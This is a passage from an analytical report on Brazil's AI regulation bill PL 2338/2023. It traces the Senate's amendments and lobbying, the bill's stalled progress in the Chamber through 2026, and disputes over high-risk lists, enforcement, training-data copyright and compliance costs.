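| Large-scale use is no longer a ground for adding high-risk systems | Lucas | Late November |

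In July, Gomes refused Lucas's request on large-scale use. He accepted it in November, explaining that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could burden too many of them. This confuses the amount of training data with how widely people use a system, which is what the criterion concerned. A program trained on a vast dataset may serve a single clinic. Scale of use is worth considering because a mistake in a system that handles millions of benefit claims does more damage than the same mistake in a small pilot. The loss is partial, since regulators can still consider the extent of a system's risks.

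The same revision made the preliminary assessment voluntary. Mecias de Jesus had asked Gomes to delete the requirement, but Gomes refused because the procedure was important for classifying risk. He then made it optional when he partly accepted an amendment from Senator Mara Gabrilli, although on this point she had asked only for a faster way to accept assessments by foreign authorities.

His position on impact assessments changed too. In July he rejected amendments by Pontes, Oliveira and Rogério, arguing that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny. By 3 December he had listed most of them as partly accepted, to remove excessive requirements. Assessments remained compulsory for high-risk systems, but regulators would decide when the public had to take part and when a simpler version was enough.

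Gomes also narrowed several entries on the high-risk list. Education systems stayed on it only if they were a deciding factor in admitting students or judging their progress. Infrastructure systems stayed only if the risk involved unlawful or abusive use, which may exclude accidents, such as one at a water plant. He removed a general right to human involvement in decisions, but left people affected by high-risk systems with the rights to an explanation, to contest decisions and to human review.

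Workers' groups gained little. In his version of 27 November, Gomes rejected every amendment on labour protection. A day later he added a guideline on training programmes. He refused Costa and Carvalho's proposal to guarantee human review when an algorithm disciplines or dismisses a worker, although the general right to human review of high-risk decisions would often cover such cases. Data Privacy Brasil saw setbacks for workers' fundamental rights in the November text but still supported it as a balance between rights and innovation (*Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial*, 2024).

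Gomes rejected some of the changes that the bill's critics wanted. He kept the guidelines on workers, which Rogério had tried to delete. He also kept the limits on live face recognition, which Mecias de Jesus had tried to remove, pointing out that errors by remote biometric systems fall mainly on marginalised groups. He refused to exempt AI systems used in courts from the high-risk list when a human supervises them, because people may trust a system's output too much to question it. The late November revision also made one ban stricter, prohibiting systems that make child sexual abuse material possible even if their makers did not intend it.

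### What the evidence on lobbying supports

Industry's main argument was about cost and competition. Lucas, who led a congressional caucus on science and technology, brought a report by the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) to the meeting of 9 July and said he had just filed new amendments. He warned that startups and young innovators could use the internet to work from other countries, and that Brazil would miss a chance to advance. Pontes, a former science minister, thought writing high-risk uses into a law would soon make it obsolete. He proposed asking whether each clause would still be true in ten years.

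Viana's reply to Lucas is the most specific evidence of industry's influence. Viana said the committee had met nine of the ten points CNI had raised, and complained that the tenth was now causing the controversy. If his count was right, CNI had obtained most of what it asked for before the larger cuts of November. Five days before Viana's reply, Gomes had singled out CNI's concerns about development and said the committee needed an agreement on them. He had also complained, without naming anyone, of groups that settled a point in negotiation and then tried to reopen it elsewhere.

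While senators and ministries were negotiating a new version, the left-wing news outlet Brasil de Fato attributed the failed committee vote to lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and to resistance from the right. The transcript of 9 July supports part of this account, since it shows opposition senators asking for delay and one of them relying on a CNI report. It does not show whether the lobbying or the senators' own objections decided the outcome. Data Privacy Brasil also protested in early December about the activity of powerful industrial sectors.

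Senators Mecias de Jesus, Lucas and Efraim Filho each proposed the same amendment to the same paragraph, so that a company that only changed an AI system's purpose would not take on a developer's duties. Three senators rarely arrive at such a technical point independently. They may have used an outside group's draft, or their offices may have coordinated. Gomes rejected all three amendments because a change of purpose can by itself raise the level of risk.

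Social networks clearly benefited from the removal of the platform provisions. Rogério, Lucas and Mecias de Jesus asked for the main deletion, and Gomes made it within days, so the link between their request and the change is well documented. The idea that platforms were behind the request is an inference. Rogério had objected to the bill's treatment of online networks since July, and the opposition had its own political reasons to resist social media regulation.

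Gomes heard from civil society groups as well as companies. On 28 November he thanked contributors including the bank federation Febraban, the technology association Brasscom, the consumer institute Idec, the children's rights group Instituto Alana and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He had received these groups' views, but the list does not show that he adopted them. On 5 December he named Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and Coalizão Direitos na Rede among the supporters of his work, and said that CNI had indicated agreement with the text and made some recommendations. Musicians and actors also supported the text because it protected copyright, and government senators were determined to keep that protection.

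Government senators therefore had reasons to accept the deal even though it removed the platform provisions. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, objected on 5 December to the two amendments that made the last cuts and promised to contest them in the full Senate. But he wanted the committee to approve the bill first, and Carvalho proposed the urgency procedure. The full Senate kept Article 77.

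### How much of the risk-based bill survived

The text the Senate passed keeps most of the bill's structure, including the bans, the high-risk list, the rights of the people affected and the fines. The retailer that screens job applicants would still have duties to those applicants. None of this was in PL 21/2020, so the Senate did not return to a principles-only law.

Gomes said the cuts in the November version made the bill rely much less on controlling AI systems before they are in use and more on controlling them afterwards, which he presented as a move away from Europe's precautionary approach. This gives regulators more to do, because they would have to find the high-risk systems that companies never classified. They might manage this with enough staff, but otherwise they would often act too late.

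The change was much larger for social networks. The November text would have required a platform whose feed posed relevant risks to assess its impact on rights and publish the conclusions. The text that passed would require the same platform to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and to protect their data and avoid unlawful discrimination, both of which other laws already require.

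## The bill in the Chamber since 2025 and what is still in dispute

PL 2338/2023 reached the Chamber in March 2025. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, chose Luísa Canziani to chair a special committee of 33 deputies and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the party Progressistas, to be its rapporteur. The committee first met on 20 May. The deputies had passed Canziani's principles-only text in 2021, but her appointment did not by itself mean a return to that approach, because Ribeiro would write the new text.

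The *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) of the Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023 set out a plan for hearings, followed by Ribeiro's report, a debate on it and a vote. Outside speakers appeared between 10 June and 30 September. Regional seminars followed in October, and Data Privacy Brasil expected the report in December.

On 10 December Coalizão Direitos na Rede published a letter to the deputies. Its 49 signatories, including a journalists' union and associations of screenwriters and composers, asked Ribeiro to release his text and allow time to study his changes to the Senate's version. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) reproduces the letter in full.

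Motta and Ribeiro later agreed to release the report on 19 May 2026 and hold the full Chamber vote on 27 May. They missed both dates because of political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the agenda, and talks with the Senate were continuing, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The Senate will have the final decision on any changes the Chamber makes, so Motta had reason to consult the senators first.

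By mid-July 2026, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). After the elections, on 23 November, the newspaper columnist Leitão described the bill as stalled (*Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, 2026). At the start of December, there was still no rapporteur's report, and neither the committee nor the full house had voted on the bill.

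The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's rules normally archive unfinished bills at that point but exempt bills from the Senate, so PL 2338/2023 should remain active. The special committee will dissolve, as temporary committees do when a legislature ends. The next Chamber would have to decide who takes over the bill, and a new rapporteur could redraft the text from scratch. Any changes would then go to a different Senate, since voters chose two of each state's three senators in October 2026.

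### Who spoke and who lobbied

Data Privacy Brasil classified the speakers at the eleven hearings that had outside guests by sector. The table shows the number of names on the organization's list and each sector's average share across those hearings.

| Sector | Named speakers | Average share of a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 25 | 33.1% |
| Government | 21 | 27.7% |
| Civil society | 14 | 21.6% |
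| Universities and research | 11 | 17.6% |

The association's summary puts researchers at 15%, but the percentages then add up to less than 100%, and the 15% does not match its figures for each hearing. The association's list also omits two academics who spoke on 16 September.

The civil society category is broad, and at least four of its fourteen speakers represented copyright owners, including record companies and book publishers. The hearing on competitiveness, both hearings on infrastructure and the second on AI in public services had no civil society speaker. The December letter's signatories complained that only one woman and one member of a civil society organisation had spoken on 10 June. Data Privacy Brasil counts two civil society speakers that day because it includes the Brazilian Computing Society. Data Privacy Brasil, whose founder Bruno Bioni was the other speaker, also signed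 the letter and sent the committee written proposals (Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025)), so it is a participant in the dispute as well as a source on it.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud business, Salesforce, IBM, the industry confederation CNI and the bank federation Febraban sent speakers. Their attendance shows that they had access, but it is weaker evidence of influence than the amendments that senators filed and Gomes accepted. The Chamber has not produced a new text that could be compared with anyone's requests.

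Evidence of lobbying outside the hearings is thin. Leitão writes that the government has identified a "big tech caucus" of deputies who want to delay both the AI bill and a competition bill aimed at large platforms. He says the companies plan to delay the AI vote for as long as possible and then have the bill leave risk classes and copyright to later regulation, but he cites no document or named source for this plan. The letters he mentions, which the industry associations Conselho Digital and ALAI sent to deputies, concerned the competition bill. The Chamber nevertheless passed that bill in early December 2026, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*.

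### Whether the law should list the high-risk uses

The Senate's text lists twelve groups of high-risk uses and lets regulators add more. Some speakers at the hearings argued that AI's risks vary too much for one classification and that each regulator should assess the risks in its own sector. Others worried that the bill's definition of excessive risk and its method of classifying systems would cause legal uncertainty. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) similarly warned in May that, unless the Chamber changes it, the bill could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it is meant to provide.

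The rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review apply only to high-risk systems. If Congress left regulators to decide which systems are high-risk, an applicant rejected by a CV-scoring program would have none of these rights until a regulator listed hiring software, and hiring has no sector regulator of its own. Companies would also have to wait to learn which of their products carried extra duties. But a health regulator probably knows more about diagnostic software than Congress does, and it can correct a mistake without a new statute. Leaving the whole list to regulators would restore a central part of PL 21/2020, which left specific rules to the sectors, although the new law could still keep its fines.

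The December letter gives some evidence for naming at least police uses in the law. Its signatories wrote, citing surveys by public defenders and human rights groups, that Brazilian police had detained black people on the basis of face recognition systems with false match rates above 90%. They did not give the number of cases or explain how the surveys calculated the rate. Wrongful detention is serious enough to justify a statutory rule even if the rate is lower, but these cases do not help decide whether other uses, such as software that grades students, belong on the list.

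Several proposals would change how the list works without abolishing it. Some speakers wanted AI in public services to count as high-risk only when it acts with a high degree of autonomy. That would spare public bodies much paperwork, but it would leave out programs that only advise an official, even if the official nearly always follows the advice. Business speakers asked for a "safe harbor", under which companies that follow international technical standards would be presumed to comply. One proposal on health was stricter than the Senate's text and would allow AI only after formal proof that it works clinically.

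Another proposal compared a foundation model, a general model on which other companies build products, to an engine, and the finished product to a car. The maker of a language model may not know whether a customer will use it to suggest recipes or to screen job applicants, so it makes sense for the company that chooses the use to bear the duties that depend on it. The Senate's text already has separate rules for general-purpose models. The remaining dispute is over how much testing the maker of a foundation model should have to do before selling it.

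### Who would enforce the law

The bill would create the SIA, a national system that joins Brazil's data protection authority (the ANPD) with the sector regulators. The ANPD would coordinate the system and regulate uses that no sector regulator covers. For example, the Central Bank would regulate a bank's credit-scoring system, while the ANPD would probably regulate a retailer's hiring software.

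The part of the bill that gives the regulator its powers has a constitutional problem. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal bodies, but a senator proposed PL 2338/2023. A fined company could argue that Congress never validly gave the regulator its powers. The Supreme Court has held that the president's signature does not cure this kind of defect.

The executive responded in December 2025 with its own bill, PL 6237/2025, which would establish the SIA and designate the ANPD as its coordinator. This would resolve the objection if Congress passed it. If deputies approved only PL 2338/2023, companies would have duties that a court might stop the ANPD from enforcing, while passing only the executive's bill would give Brazil an AI regulator before Congress had decided what companies must do.

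Speakers also disagreed about whether the ANPD is the right choice. Some wanted a new authority, because the extra work could overload existing bodies and their powers might overlap. Others thought strengthening the ANPD and Anatel, the telecoms regulator, would be cheaper and legally safer. Four of the seven speakers at the hearing on this question, on 6 August 2025, came from the Central Bank, Anatel, the ANPD and the justice ministry, so bodies that the bill would empower were heavily represented. Data Privacy Brasil's account of the hearings contains no staffing or budget figures for either option. A new authority would not end the overlap, because the Central Bank would still supervise banks.

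Regulators have begun to act under their existing powers. The ANPD runs a regulatory sandbox in which three companies are testing AI for railway management, medicine and the security of autonomous agents until December 2026. TozziniFreire also describes rules for particular sectors. Since 26 August 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine has required doctors to make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and has banned AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. Anatel has made eight principles, including non-discrimination and explainability, binding on telecoms companies. The securities regulator has only set up a division to write guidelines. These measures give some new protection to patients and telephone customers but none to job applicants.

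Deputies may also regulate AI through narrower bills. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on AI and consumers, which provides for transparency duties, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). This bill would not help the applicant either unless it covered more than consumer relations.

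### Whether developers must pay for training material

The Senate's text requires developers to pay for the protected works they use to train commercial AI and lets copyright owners refuse that use. PL 21/2020, which the Chamber passed, had a copyright exception for training, so the two houses have voted for nearly opposite rules on this point.

Cultural and publishing groups asked the special committee to keep the copyright chapter. They want developers to pay for using works in training, and some experts would also require developers to keep a record of everything they use. The argument for charging at this stage is that a developer benefits from a song or article even if the finished model never reproduces it. Signatories of the December letter also asked for fair payment, transparency and control by creators.

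Most technology companies at the hearings replied that they could not license everything in advance. They proposed an opt-out through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages not to collect. Payment would then either depend on commercial use of the model's output or go through a collective scheme. Some experts argued that training does not infringe copyright unless it uses individual works, and that traditional copyright payments would drive away investment in AI.

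The companies are right that individual licences would be unworkable for much of the material. If a developer paid R$10 million for a training set of 100 million works, each work would earn ten centavos, less than the cost of finding its owner. But this supports collective licensing, which the music industry already uses, rather than free use. The opt-out protects works only partly, because a newspaper can put instructions on its own website but not on every site that copies its articles, and an instruction added today does not remove an article from a model already trained on it. Payment for outputs is also hard to administer, because a generated paragraph may draw slightly on thousands of texts without resembling any of them.

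Investment is a more difficult question. Copyright law generally applies country by country, so a rule that covered only training in Brazil would burden Brazilian developers and leave foreign ones free to train elsewhere. A rule that applied to any model sold in Brazil would treat both groups alike, but Brazil would then have to obtain training records from companies abroad.

Disclosure of training data may be easier to agree on than payment. Under almost any payment system, copyright owners need to know which works a developer used. In August 2026 Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, told Congress's communication council that transparency about training data should serve the governance of communication as well as copyright owners. He also warned against requirements that would discourage developing models in Brazil (Senado Notícias' *Marco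 legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026)).

The payment duty was still in the bill in November 2026, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). The plan that Leitão attributes to the companies, to leave copyright to later regulation, could have much the same effect as deleting the chapter. In Brazil only a statute can create a new obligation, so a regulator could set the details of a duty to pay but could hardly create one.

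### What compliance would cost

Critics of the bill told the committee it would add costs and make it harder for new developers to enter the market. They may well be right, but Data Privacy Brasil's account of the hearings includes no estimate of what an impact assessment would cost or how many companies would need one. Supporters said that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty, but they gave no measurements either. The association writes that nothing indicates that well-designed regulation harms innovation, which is weak reassurance with so little data on either side.

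The concern is most plausible for small companies, because much of the cost of an assessment does not depend on sales. A hypothetical R$100,000 assessment would take a tenth of the annual revenue of a startup with R$1 million in sales, but a negligible share of a large bank's. The Senate's text requires regulators to set lighter rules for small firms, and speakers in the Chamber proposed a compliance seal designed for them, as well as public computing facilities they could share. Some public officials wanted similar allowances for small municipalities. Congress cannot fully grant such allowances while also applying the same rules to everyone, as some private-sector speakers asked, arguing that differing rules create legal uncertainty.

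In June 2026 Ribeiro said he did not intend to add tax breaks for data centres to the bill, because a separate bill on them was already before the Senate (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026). Such tax breaks could lower the price of computing, but they would not reduce the work of testing a hiring program for discrimination.

Delaying the bill also has drawbacks, and the evidence on these is poor too. The December letter cites unnamed cybersecurity reports that frauds using AI, such as voice cloning, rose by more than 300% between 2022 and 2024. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how much the bill would help, since criminals who clone voices are unlikely to label their recordings as synthetic.

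Brazil could now collect better data. The medical council's rules have required hospitals to set up internal governance for AI, and a survey of hospitals could measure the hours and money this took. The ANPD could ask the three companies in its sandbox for the same information. According to TozziniFreire's summary, the first monitoring report on the sandbox covers the testing environments, communication with a University of São Paulo research centre and methods such as synthetic data, but not costs.
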